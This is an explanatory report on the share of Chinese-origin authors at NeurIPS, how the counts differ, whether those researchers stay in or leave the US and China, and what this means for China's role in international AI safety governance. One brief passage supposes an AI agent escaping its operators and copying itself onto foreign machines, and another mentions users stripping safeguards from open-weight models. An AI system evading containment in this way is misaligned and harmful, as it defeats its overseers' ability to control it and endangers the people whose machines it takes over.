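# Chinese-origin researchers in leading AI publications and China's place in international AI safety governance

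## What do the terms mean, and how did the question arise?

Researchers who earned their first university degree in China write a large share of the papers at the leading conferences on artificial intelligence (AI). They are usually counted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly machine-learning conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put their share of NeurIPS authors at 29% in 2019. *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, gave a figure of 57.4% for 2025, citing a study by the think tank Carnegie China. Many of these researchers work in the United States. Over roughly the same years, governments began to build international bodies to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and they have disagreed about how much to include the Chinese government. One argument for giving it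 a larger role is based on these researchers.

The counts of Chinese-origin researchers grew out of a debate about national rivalry. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in the United States, published *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* in 2019. Its staff complained that arguments over Chinese and American AI capabilities were "long on bombast and short on data". Rivalry remained a concern in later studies. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) wanted to know whether American universities were training people who would later build the AI of a geopolitical rival. Nobody made these counts to decide who should sit on a safety body, so using them for that requires some care.

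### How AI researchers publish

Machine learning researchers publish mainly in conference papers rather than journal articles, the main form of publication in many other sciences. They submit papers by a yearly deadline, other researchers review the submissions over the following months, and accepted papers are presented at a meeting.

NeurIPS (2026) describes its review procedure in its *Main Track Handbook*. A paper's main text may be up to nine pages long and must not reveal who wrote it. Reviewers, who are researchers in the field and often have their own papers under review, write assessments. The authors reply, and the reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of submissions. The area chair and a senior area chair make an initial decision, and the program chairs check doubtful cases. The anonymity is imperfect because authors may post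 a version with their names online before the review ends, and NeurIPS only tells reviewers not to look for it. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* adds that the senior area chairs and program chairs can see the names.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that 20,518 reviewers handled 21,575 main-track submissions for the 2025 conference, and the chairs accepted 5,290 (24.52%). That rate is ordinary for a leading AI conference. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, accepted 4,089 of 16,092 papers (about 25%) in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Most authors present their work on a poster. A few give a talk, called an oral; NeurIPS (2025) listed 87 in its fact sheet. Some talent studies treat researchers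 with oral papers as a separate elite.

Acceptance is a rough signal of quality. The 2025 chairs wrote that growth had forced them to recruit less experienced reviewers, and that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors while staying silent or critical in private. These problems can decide the outcome for a single paper, but they affect a country's share of authors much less, since random errors mostly cancel out across thousands of papers. A bias for or against papers from that country would not cancel out, so leaks in the anonymity of the review process could matter.

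By convention, a paper's first author usually did most of the work and the last is often the supervisor, though practice varies, and NeurIPS lets authors change the order, but not add or remove names, after acceptance. Author order does not affect the talent counts. MacroPolo counts every author in its sample once when it counts researchers. To rank institutions, it gives each paper a value of 1 and divides that equally among the authors. A paper by one Stanford researcher and four from Tsinghua University in Beijing therefore gives Stanford 0.2 and Tsinghua 0.8, even if the idea and most of the work came from Stanford.

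### Why NeurIPS stands in for the field

MacroPolo chose NeurIPS because it is selective, because many researchers regard it as the top AI conference, and because its papers concentrate on neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind most recent progress. It could have counted citations, meaning how often other papers refer to a work, but judged them easier to distort because survey articles collect them easily and groups of authors can agree to cite one another. Studies that use citations instead tend to give China a substantially larger share of world AI research.

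The talent studies define a top-tier researcher as someone who has had a paper accepted at NeurIPS. MacroPolo describes this group as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. But that rate measures the share of submitted papers that were accepted, so it can't show where a researcher ranks among all researchers. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, so "top-tier" now covers far more people than when the counts began. The definition also excludes anyone who does not publish, including engineers whose employers keep their work secret.

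NeurIPS 2026 may be a poor sample for another reason. Its original handbook excluded submissions from institutions under certain American sanctions, and the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to boycott the conference. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* that NeurIPS apologised and changed the text. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* that the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to fund attendance and would not automatically recognise 2026 NeurIPS papers in its own evaluations. A fall in the number of authors from China that year would therefore be weak evidence of a fall in talent.

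### Chinese-origin and China-based

In this report, a Chinese-origin researcher is one whose first university degree is from China. A China-based researcher works or studies at an institution in China, whatever their origin. Take four invented people. Li took her first degree at Tsinghua and works for Google in California, so she is Chinese-origin but not China-based. Zhang, who also graduated from Tsinghua and works at DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, is both. Chen was born in Chengdu but is neither, because she took her first degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and stayed in Boston. Carter, an American with a first degree from Michigan who teaches at a university in Beijing, is China-based but not Chinese-origin.

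| Person | First degree | Workplace | Chinese-origin? | China-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Tsinghua | Google, California | Yes | No |
| Zhang | Tsinghua | DeepSeek, Hangzhou | Yes | Yes |
| Chen (born in China) | MIT | Boston | No | No |
| Carter (American) | Michigan | University in Beijing | No | Yes |

Half of this group is Chinese-origin and half is China-based, but only Zhang is both. In the real data, the two shares also differ in size. Among 2025 authors, 57.4% had a first degree from China, while 40.6% worked there, according to Segye Ilbo.

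A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who now work there. Of the same four people, Li and Zhang took their first degrees in China and only Zhang works there now, so China's rate is 50%. The American rate is also 50%, because Chen stayed and Carter left. Chen's birthplace doesn't affect the calculation.

Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". Researchers use it because it is usually easy to find on a personal website or LinkedIn profile, while birthplace and citizenship often are not. It misclassifies people like Chen. MacroPolo tried to catch such cases in its 2019 count by also looking for high schools. It would have recorded Chen as Chinese if it had found her high school in Chengdu, and as American if it had not. The first degree also doesn't establish anyone's citizenship or loyalty. Li may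 by now be an American citizen, and Chen may still hold a Chinese passport.

Other studies define the group differently. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* describes research at Stanford University on "returnees", defined as ethnically Chinese scientists whose affiliation moves from overseas to China. If Chen took a job in Shanghai, she would be a returnee. So would a colleague of Chinese descent who made the same move but was born in California and had never lived in China. Neither counts as Chinese-origin when origin is defined by first degree, so figures from the two kinds of study do not belong in one series.

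Counts also differ in how they define a researcher's workplace. If Li moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, the 2019 count would have given her an American affiliation because it used the employer's headquarters. MacroPolo (2020) switched to the researcher's own location, which makes her China-based, and the later version of the tracker records the headquarters separately. MacroPolo also includes Hong Kong in China.

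People also move between these categories. Sheehan and Zhuang write that Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and returned to China in 2023 to found the AI company Moonshot AI. He was a Chinese-origin researcher throughout and became China-based when he returned.

### What AI safety governance is for

AI safety governance consists of the laws, tests, standards and agreements that governments and companies use to try to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Much of it is domestic. For example, a government can require a company on its territory to test a model before release, or fine it for hiding an accident. But some risks start in one country and cause harm in another.

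One example is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. A user in a second country can remove the safeguards and use the model to attack a hospital's computers in a third. The developer cannot recall the copies, and the third country's government has no authority over the developer. Such models can be close to the state of the art. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes a pattern in which an American laboratory releases a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind.

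Loss of control could cross borders as well. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, often with access to the internet. If its operators fail to contain it, it may break into machines abroad or copy itself onto them, much as computer worms have spread for decades. People working under several governments may then have to shut it down, and they will need to know quickly where it came from.

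Competition creates a different danger. A company may release a model despite finding a worrying flaw in it, because a foreign rival is only a few months behind. Its government may hesitate to impose a delay for the same reason. Each side would prefer that both test properly, but neither wants to be the only one that waits.

### What a seat can mean

A seat here means formal participation by the Chinese government, or by a body it designates, in an international AI safety body or agreement. That covers several quite different arrangements:

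- **A summit invitation.** Officials attend and may sign a joint statement, usually without legal force. Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 on these terms.
- **A place on a scientific panel.** The government nominates an expert, who helps to assess the research and write a common report. The expert can influence what the report treats as established, but has no say over any country's laws.
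- **Membership of a testing network.** AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, compare methods and sometimes run tests together. Members may learn how others probe a model for dangerous abilities, which is more sensitive than anything on a summit agenda.
- **A treaty signature.** The state takes on legal duties, generally once it has ratified the text. The other parties will want verification, the means by which they check that everyone keeps the agreement, such as inspections of data centres.
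- **A bilateral channel.** Two governments talk directly, through regular meetings or a hotline for AI accidents. Other countries need not take part.

Someone could sensibly want a hotline with Beijing but oppose Chinese membership of a testing network, so arguments about "a seat" tend to go wrong when they don't name the arrangement.

A track-two dialogue, in which scientists or former officials talk without speaking for their governments, is not a seat, although it may help lead to one. A panel member's nationality or education does not give a country a seat either. If the United States nominated Li to a scientific panel, the panel would include a Chinese-origin researcher, but China would gain no representation. China would gain representation if it nominated Carter, who is not of Chinese origin.

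### The argument

Chinese-origin researchers do much of the world's leading AI work. China should therefore take part in governing the risks of that work.

The opening sentence is about people and the next is about a state, so connecting them requires an unstated claim that companies and universities in China can themselves build systems dangerous enough to need international rules. Li's papers do not establish this, since her work adds to Google's capabilities. Her case is not unusual. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

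Even if Chinese institutions have that ability, anyone arguing for China's inclusion on that basis must still show that safety agreements would work worse without Beijing, and that the gain from including it exceeds what other countries would risk. There might also be reasons to give China a seat that are unrelated to where researchers went to university. Later sections examine each step, starting with the size of the Chinese-origin share.

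## What share of leading AI researchers come from China?

Either 51% or 57% of authors at NeurIPS 2025 had a first degree from China, depending on the count. Among authors working in the United States, the share was about 35% by one count and probably around 42% by the other. People often quote the share for all authors when they mean the share for those in the United States, or the reverse. This made little difference in 2019, when the shares were 29% and 27% respectively.

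### The counts since 2018

MacroPolo began with the 2018 conference, which had 3,824 authors. Its staff identified the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, randomly selected 69 of them, and searched for where each had studied and now worked. From the results they estimated that 955 authors, about 25% of the total, were born in China. The estimated share of Chinese-surnamed authors who were born in China has a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, which amounts to about 2 points either way in the share of all authors.

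The staff also checked the 113 people who wrote that year's oral papers. Ten of them (9%) were born in China, and all ten worked at an American institution or were about to join one. The Chinese share was much lower in this most selective group, although with only ten people, one or two more papers could have changed it noticeably.

For the next two counts, MacroPolo sampled papers instead of surnames. It drew 175 papers at random from the 2019 conference and looked up all 675 authors, then did the same for 2022 with 186 papers and 867 authors. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 points for both years, roughly what a random sample of 180 papers would produce. A sample of 867 people picked independently would have a margin of about 3 points. The wider margin is safer because co-authors often come from the same university, so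 each additional co-author adds less information than a person picked at random.

With that margin, the true share was between 22% and 36% in 2019 and between 40% and 54% in 2022. These ranges don't overlap, so chance can't explain the rise. The best estimate of its size is 18 points, but anything from about 8 to 28 would fit the samples.

The Economist was one of two organisations that then counted authors at the 2025 conference. According to the Vietnamese newspaper VnEconomy, it analysed more than 4,000 authors and found that 51% were Chinese, up from 29% in 2019, while the American share fell from 20% to 12%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the Chinese group as researchers who "began their careers in China", which could mean several things. But the 29% for 2019 is MacroPolo's figure for researchers with first degrees from China, so The Economist very likely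 also counted by first degree.

VnEconomy credits the 2025 analysis to MacroPolo. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), calls it an independent analysis by The Economist, which is more plausible because MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Economist may have used MacroPolo's method and older data.

The other count came from Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment, whose researchers Damien Ma and Binyi Yang took over the talent tracker. They used AI tools to collect the career histories of far more people than MacroPolo could look up by hand. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives a sample of 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Of those sampled, 5,903 (57.4%) had a first degree from China and 1,369 (13.3%) had one from the United States. Carnegie's sample for 2022 was also larger than MacroPolo's. It covered 3,153 of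 that year's 9,617 authors, of whom 1,460 (46.3%) were of Chinese origin. Because the two samples differ, the Chinese share for 2022 appears as 46% in some places and 47% in others.

The first percentage column in the table shows a share of all authors, wherever they work, and the second shows a share of only those who work in the United States or for American institutions.

| Conference | Count | Authors examined | Chinese-origin share of all authors | Chinese-origin share of authors in the US |
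|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | MacroPolo | 69, drawn from 1,087 with Chinese surnames | 25% | – |
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 38% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 3,153 | 46% | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist, as reported by VnEconomy | More than 4,000 | 51% | About 35% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | About 4 points above 2022 |

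The 2018 row isn't fully comparable with the others because MacroPolo determined researchers' origins that year by where they went to high school, when it could find that information. The increase from 25% to 29% may partly reflect this change in method.

The 6-point gap between the two counts for 2025 is too wide to be chance if both samples were random. Even if each paper's authors all came from the same country, so that The Economist's 4,000 authors gave no more information than their 900 or so papers, its margin of error would be only a little over 3 points. Carnegie's would be about 2. The two teams must have selected or classified authors differently, but it isn't clear how.

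The two counts agree more closely on where researchers work. City AM reports that about 37% of top researchers in The Economist's analysis were based in China, compared with 41% in Carnegie's. Dividing each figure by that count's Chinese-origin share gives 0.73 and 0.72 researchers working in China for each one educated there. The counts therefore differ mainly on how many top researchers are of Chinese origin.

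### The share among researchers in the United States

The second measure equals the Chinese-origin share of all authors times the fraction of those researchers who work in the United States, divided by the share of all authors who work there.

Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese-origin researchers made up 27% of authors at American institutions in 2019. That year, Chinese-origin researchers were 29% of all authors, 56% of them worked or studied at American institutions, and those institutions had 59% of all authors. In a group of 1,000 authors, 590 would be at American institutions, and 162 of those would be among the 290 of Chinese origin.

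The raw head count gives a slightly lower figure. Of the 675 authors in the sample, 100 were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions, and 59% of 675 is about 398, so the share would be 25%. One possible reason for the difference is that MacroPolo's percentages by origin left out authors whose first degree it could not find. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) estimated that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers if everyone from China had to leave. That estimate probably went by where researchers lived, while the 27% went by where their employers were headquartered. The differences are small enough to ignore for most purposes, but 27% is best read as "about a quarter".

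By 2022 the share had reached 38%, according to the Paulson Institute figure cited by KrASIA. MacroPolo found that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of those at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019. Subtracting the Chinese share leaves 37% for those of American origin, up from 31%.

For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reports only the change in the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States, a rise of 4 percentage points. Adding that to MacroPolo's 38% gives 42%, but this is an estimate because the two figures come from different samples.

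Carnegie's other figures imply that at most about 52% of US-based authors were of Chinese origin. Carnegie found that 69% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China, so 31% worked elsewhere. If all of them had worked in the United States, they would have made up 57% times 31% of all authors, or nearly 18%. The United States had 34% of all authors, so their share of the US total would have been about 52%, or roughly 1,830 people out of 3,500. The real share must be lower, because some of the 1,830 work in places such as Singapore, Britain and Canada.

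The same calculation for 2022 lowers the limit further. That year, 46% of authors were of Chinese origin, 43% of those worked outside China, and 46% of all authors worked in the United States. The share of US-based researchers who came from China therefore can't have been above 43% in 2022, and if it then rose by 4 points, it can't have been much above 47% in 2025. An estimate of 42% is comfortably below that limit and would put about 1,480 Chinese-origin authors in the United States and about 350 in other countries outside China.

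The Economist's figure of about 35% is slightly below MacroPolo's 38% for 2022, while Carnegie's 42% is slightly above it. Some of the gap between The Economist and Carnegie is to be expected, since The Economist also found a smaller share of Chinese-origin researchers worldwide, 51% compared with Carnegie's 57%. Reducing Carnegie's 42% in the same proportion gives just under 38%. The remaining difference of about 3 points is within the error of this sort of estimate. The evidence supports a share of between a third and a little over two-fifths, but it doesn't show whether the share has risen or fallen since 2022.

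Between 2019 and 2025, the Chinese-origin share of leading AI researchers rose by 22 or 28 percentage points worldwide, but by between 8 and 15 points in the United States. Most of the additional Chinese-origin researchers work in China.

### Where the authors work

In 2019, 59% of the authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2025 China was ahead, with 40.6% working there and 34.2% in the United States, according to Carnegie figures reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

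Sources differ on the figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang report 42% for the United States and 28% for China, from MacroPolo's sample, while Carnegie reports 46% and 27%. The most likely explanation is that Carnegie used its larger sample of 3,153 authors for that year. MacroPolo's margin of error was 7 points, so a second sample could easily differ from it by 4 points for the United States and 1 for China.

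The size of the sample remains the better explanation for the difference, though it isn't confirmed. Another possible explanation is that one figure counts researchers by their location and the other by their employer's headquarters. Counting by headquarters generally raises the American figure, because large American companies run laboratories abroad, so this would explain the difference if Carnegie's 46% went by headquarters and the 42% by location. The wording suggests the reverse, since Carnegie describes its figure as the share of talent working in the United States, while Sheehan and Zhuang write about the share held by American institutions.

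Carnegie's figures show the American share falling by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, but starting from MacroPolo's 42% gives a fall of only 8 points. It is safer to compare Carnegie's 2025 figures with its 2022 figures.

The counts treat doctoral students as researchers at their university, so "works in" also includes "studies in". A student who left Beijing last year for a doctorate in California is counted as working in the United States, but may not stay there. China AI Atlas, a website that follows the careers of AI researchers with Chinese affiliations, warns that recent groups of graduates are very large and that many of these people have not yet had to decide where to settle. It counts 164 people who finished a doctorate in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. Any count by current workplace therefore consists mostly of people early in their careers.

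### What the first degree misses

Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known AI researchers in the United States, grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, according to 凤凰网, so a count by first degree records her as American. Because of cases like hers, such counts understate how many researchers were born or raised in China.

A few errors overstate the Chinese share instead. A Korean or Pakistani student who takes a first degree in Beijing counts as Chinese-origin, as does a graduate of a Hong Kong university, wherever that person grew up. These cases are probably less common than ones like Fei-Fei Li's, but no one has measured either group among NeurIPS authors.

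MacroPolo acknowledged in its first count that the method might slightly understate the Chinese share. It suggested that another gap might partly offset this, since its staff had dropped some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions whose education they could not trace. That seems wrong for the share of Chinese-born authors, because almost all of the people dropped were probably born in China, and leaving them out would lower the share further. The two gaps could offset each other only in the figures for where researchers work, because the first removes Chinese-born people mostly from American institutions and the second removes them from Chinese ones.

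### The authors nobody looked up

Authors print their affiliations on their papers, so researchers can count workplaces without sampling. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), at the AI World project, read the affiliations on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found the research increasingly concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. But papers don't list where their authors went to university. Researchers have to find that out separately, so every estimate of origin leaves people out.

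Carnegie's count leaves out 60% of the authors. The Hindustan Times points out that the information depended on authors keeping structured profiles that list their education and current job. People who keep such profiles may differ from people who don't. If the remaining 40% were a random selection, the omission would hardly matter, because 10,280 people are more than enough.

The overall Chinese-origin share would fall to 50% if 45% of the missing authors were of Chinese origin, compared with 57% of those in the sample. It would match The Economist's 51% if the figure for missing authors were about 47%. A gap of 10 or 12 points between people with and without a profile is possible, so the missing authors could explain the disagreement between the two counts. The true share could also be above 57%. For example, researchers at Chinese universities may have less reason to keep a detailed profile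 in English, in which case the count has missed a disproportionate number of them.

A return to the 2019 share of 29% would be very surprising, since it would mean that only about 10% of the missing authors are of Chinese origin.

Profiles also go out of date. An old profile still gives the right origin, because a first degree never changes, but it may give the wrong workplace. Someone who moved from Seattle to Shanghai without updating a profile, for example, would still appear to work in the United States. Ma and Yang recorded workplaces in the year after the conference, so their figures for NeurIPS 2025 describe where people were in 2026.

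### Counting people and counting work

The studies measure how many people took part, not how much each contributed, so papers with longer author lists can have more effect on a country's share. If a conference had two papers, one by eight Chinese-origin researchers and one by two Americans, Chinese-origin researchers would be 80% of the authors but would have written half of the papers.

Papers in MacroPolo's samples had an average of 3.9 authors in 2019 and 4.7 in 2022. If teams in China are larger than teams elsewhere, counting individual researchers overstates China's share of the research.

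Counting only first authors would avoid this problem but introduce another, because first authors are often doctoral students. According to Digital Science figures reported in VnEconomy, 47% of China's leading AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries. A count of first authors might well increase the Chinese share, while a count of last authors, who are usually more senior, might reduce it. Neither would be the correct measure of who does leading AI research. The headline percentages are best read as describing the field's workforce, including its trainees.

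### A much larger conference

NeurIPS had 3,824 authors in 2018, 9,617 in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. Because the total grew so fast, a group's share can fall while its number of authors rises.

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors with a first degree from the United States fell from about 20% to 13% in Carnegie's samples. If those percentages hold for the whole conference, the number of such authors still rose from about 1,900 to 3,400, while the number of Chinese-origin authors rose from about 4,450 to 14,700. About 64% of the authors the conference added had a first degree from China.

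Growth may also have changed who the authors are. If many of the new authors are students publishing for the first time, the 2025 figures cover a broader and more junior group than the 2019 figures. The 2018 oral papers suggest that a narrower definition could give a much lower Chinese share, or at least that it once did. In its 2022 count, MacroPolo still found that the United States was by far the leading workplace for researchers with oral papers, whom it treats as roughly the top 2%.

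Widening the definition has the opposite effect on the comparison between countries, increasing China's lead over the United States. Digital Science, as 凤凰网 reports, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology outlet TMTPost, described a study, co-written by a United Nations investment office, that put China's AI research workforce at 52,000. Both sources count people in China, wherever they studied. Digital Science's figures give China more than three and a half researchers for every one in the United States, while the ratio among NeurIPS authors is only about 1.2 to 1.

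### Laboratories that publish little

NeurIPS authors are a poor sample of the people who build frontier models, because secrecy keeps many of those people out of conference papers. The Hindustan Times reports that Carnegie's data contain too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say that this affects the trend they found for Europe but not the trends for the United States and China. Even if those two trends are right, the shares themselves could still be wrong for industry.

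The limited evidence from inside companies is mixed. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Meta's figure is above the share among US-based NeurIPS authors. OpenAI's is well below it, even though OpenAI's figure counts any degree from a Chinese university and the NeurIPS share counts only first degrees. Two teams are too few to establish an average, but they show that the NeurIPS percentages should not be applied to any particular company.

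### False figures under MacroPolo's name

According to a different set of figures that spread during 2026, 38% of elite AI researchers were educated in China, 72% of those now work in the United States, and only 11% remain in China. The Indian Express reported these as the findings of MacroPolo's latest tracker. NSPC Batten (2026) repeated the 72% figure in a policy handout on AI talent, crediting it to "one AI research tracker".

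These figures can't be reconciled with Carnegie's finding that 69% of Chinese-origin researchers are in China. They come from a website called MacroPolo Archive, and there is good reason to think MacroPolo's staff did not produce them.

The site uses a domain where MacroPolo's staff had posted a closing notice saying that no new work would appear there. It has since published new work, including MacroPolo Archive's *The EU's AI Watermark Mandate Is Here. Now What?* (2026), which is dated September 2026, about a year after the closure. The site labels its version of the tracker "Version 3.0", the same number as the edition that Carnegie China published as MacroPolo's successor.

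*America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* is dated June 9, 2020 and carries the names of Joy Dantong Ma, Matt Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot. MacroPolo published an article with nearly the same title that day, based on NeurIPS 2019. The version on the new site describes researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2024, which took place more than four years later, so someone has rewritten the article and kept the original date.

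The author count in MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* is too low to be complete. The tracker claims to have identified all the authors at three conferences, and it counts 4,622 people. Those conferences accepted 9,087 papers, which would mean about one author for every two papers. NeurIPS alone had more than twice as many authors in 2022 as the tracker counts for all three conferences. The site says that it left out authors from industry where it could, but that can't account for a gap this large.

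Its figures for earlier years are also wrong. It says China kept 16% of its top researchers in 2019, but MacroPolo's real figure was 34%. MacroPolo Archive's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024) reports that China first overtook the United States as a source of researchers in 2022, but China already led by 29% to 20% in the real tracker's 2019 data. The site also gives two different figures for the share educated in China, 38% in its tracker and 47% on its home page.

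The 47% figure is genuine. The Paulson Institute (2024), MacroPolo's parent organisation, announced it in March 2024 as the result for NeurIPS 2022. The 72% figure does not appear in the real tracker's published findings. Most likely, someone took over the domain after MacroPolo left it and mixed old results with numbers that have no data behind them. It is not known who did this or why.

The 38% figure is the easiest of these to mistake for a real one because MacroPolo's parent published the same number for 2022, as the Chinese-origin share of top researchers at American organisations. The false claim applies it to top researchers worldwide, which would put China almost 20 percentage points below Carnegie's count for 2025.

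## Are the Chinese and American research communities separating?

The two communities are separating slowly, mostly because a growing share of newer researchers work in China. Of the Chinese-origin researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, nearly nine in ten were still there in 2025. Few papers have authors from institutions in both countries. In March 2026, China's largest federation of scientists also withdrew its support from that year's NeurIPS because of a dispute over American sanctions.

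### Researchers who had already moved

In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample were still at American institutions. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three to institutions in other countries.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three people had founded startups in the United States.

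With a sample of 100, sampling error means the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. The result is therefore consistent with either no change or a fall of up to about ten points.

Sheehan told KrASIA that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had kept these people. He had reason to expect more departures. From 2018 the American government imposed or proposed limits on visas for Chinese students, and slow renewals left many of them unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In February 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China restricted arrivals the next month. Even in late 2025, airlines ran fewer than 30% as many daily flights between the two countries as before the pandemic. Many researchers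 also felt under suspicion.

The ten who went to China included two founders of startups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, has raised more than a billion dollars. He counts the same in the return rate as a doctoral student who stayed in the United States, so a low rate doesn't show that returning researchers have had little effect on Chinese AI.

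The Stanford research on returnees that Times Higher Education describes seems to point the other way. The researchers examined the output of 1.2 million scholars and counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. But these figures cover every science and returnees from every country, and they don't show what share of Chinese scientists abroad left. If the group abroad is large and growing, more scientists can return each year while most stay.

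Times Higher Education also reports that more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for jobs in China in the first eight months of 2026. Sheehan and Zhuang had finished their count by then, so if AI researchers have begun to leave faster since 2025, no one following the original 100 would have seen it yet.

### Researchers who never left

By the Carnegie Endowment's count, China's retention rate among NeurIPS authors rose from 57% for the 2022 conference to 69% for the 2025 conference. The 2019 rate was 37% according to Sheehan and Zhuang, or 34% in MacroPolo's own tracker. China now retains a larger share of its researchers than Europe (60%), but a smaller share than South Korea (77%) or the United States (89%).

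The retention rate can rise without many people returning home, so the increase is compatible with 87 out of 100 staying in America. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people for six years, while the retention rate compares researchers who published at one conference with mostly different researchers who published at another.

The 2019 sample had about 180 Chinese-origin researchers. If ten of them moved from the United States to China and nobody moved the other way, the group's retention rate would rise by 5 to 6 percentage points. The rate rose by 32 points between the 2019 and 2025 conferences. Returns on the scale that Sheehan and Zhuang found would explain about a sixth of this increase, and new authors who already worked in China account for most of the rest.

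If Carnegie's rates applied to all the authors at each conference, about 2,500 Chinese-origin authors would have been working in China in 2022 and 10,100 in 2025. The number working outside China would have risen from about 1,900 to 4,600. The group abroad therefore more than doubled while the retention rate was rising, but the group in China grew faster and gained about three-quarters of the additional authors.

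Some of the rise in measured retention may reflect a change in who publishes at NeurIPS rather than in who emigrates. Suppose half of the best students at a university in Wuhan always went abroad, and those who stayed rarely submitted to NeurIPS before 2022. Once they began submitting, the measured retention rate would rise even though the same share of students still left.

Applicants' choices seem to have changed too. In 2026, a computer science professor at a leading American public university told Rachel Cheung of The Wire China, a news magazine, that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. This is one person's experience, but it concerns the two universities whose graduates American departments have most wanted.

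Broader evidence comes from Stanford's yearly AI Index. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, and gives 80% for the past year alone. If the second figure means that arrivals fell 80% in one year, they were still at about 55% of the 2017 level the year before. Records of recent moves are often incomplete, so part of the sudden drop could disappear in later data. The figures cover scholars from all countries, and more were still arriving than leaving.

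Carnegie's Ma and Yang suggest that researchers stay in China because its growing AI industry makes it easier for graduates to find jobs, and because American visa restrictions make it harder for them to leave for the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang add that five or ten years ago China had few places to do research at the global forefront, but now a researcher can do that work there in their first language.

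The role of pay is less clear. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Ma said that pay in China had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large as those at big Chinese technology companies. Ma may have been referring to the few people whom several AI companies want to hire, and Lee to a wider group of employees.

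### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

The Carnegie Endowment also gives a ratio of 30 to 1 for what it calls the balance of talent flows between the United States and China. The ratio compares how many researchers from each country are in the other, not how many move each year. Carnegie explains the 2022 figure, 46 to 1, as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, so someone who left Beijing in 2009 counts the same as someone who left last year.

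The same applies to its figures for net gains and losses, which are 2,145 researchers gained by the United States and 1,729 lost by China. The American gain is the number of sampled authors who work in the United States, about 3,500, minus the 1,369 who have a first degree from there. China's loss is the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees minus the nearly 4,200 who work in China. Neither figure measures how many people moved during 2025.

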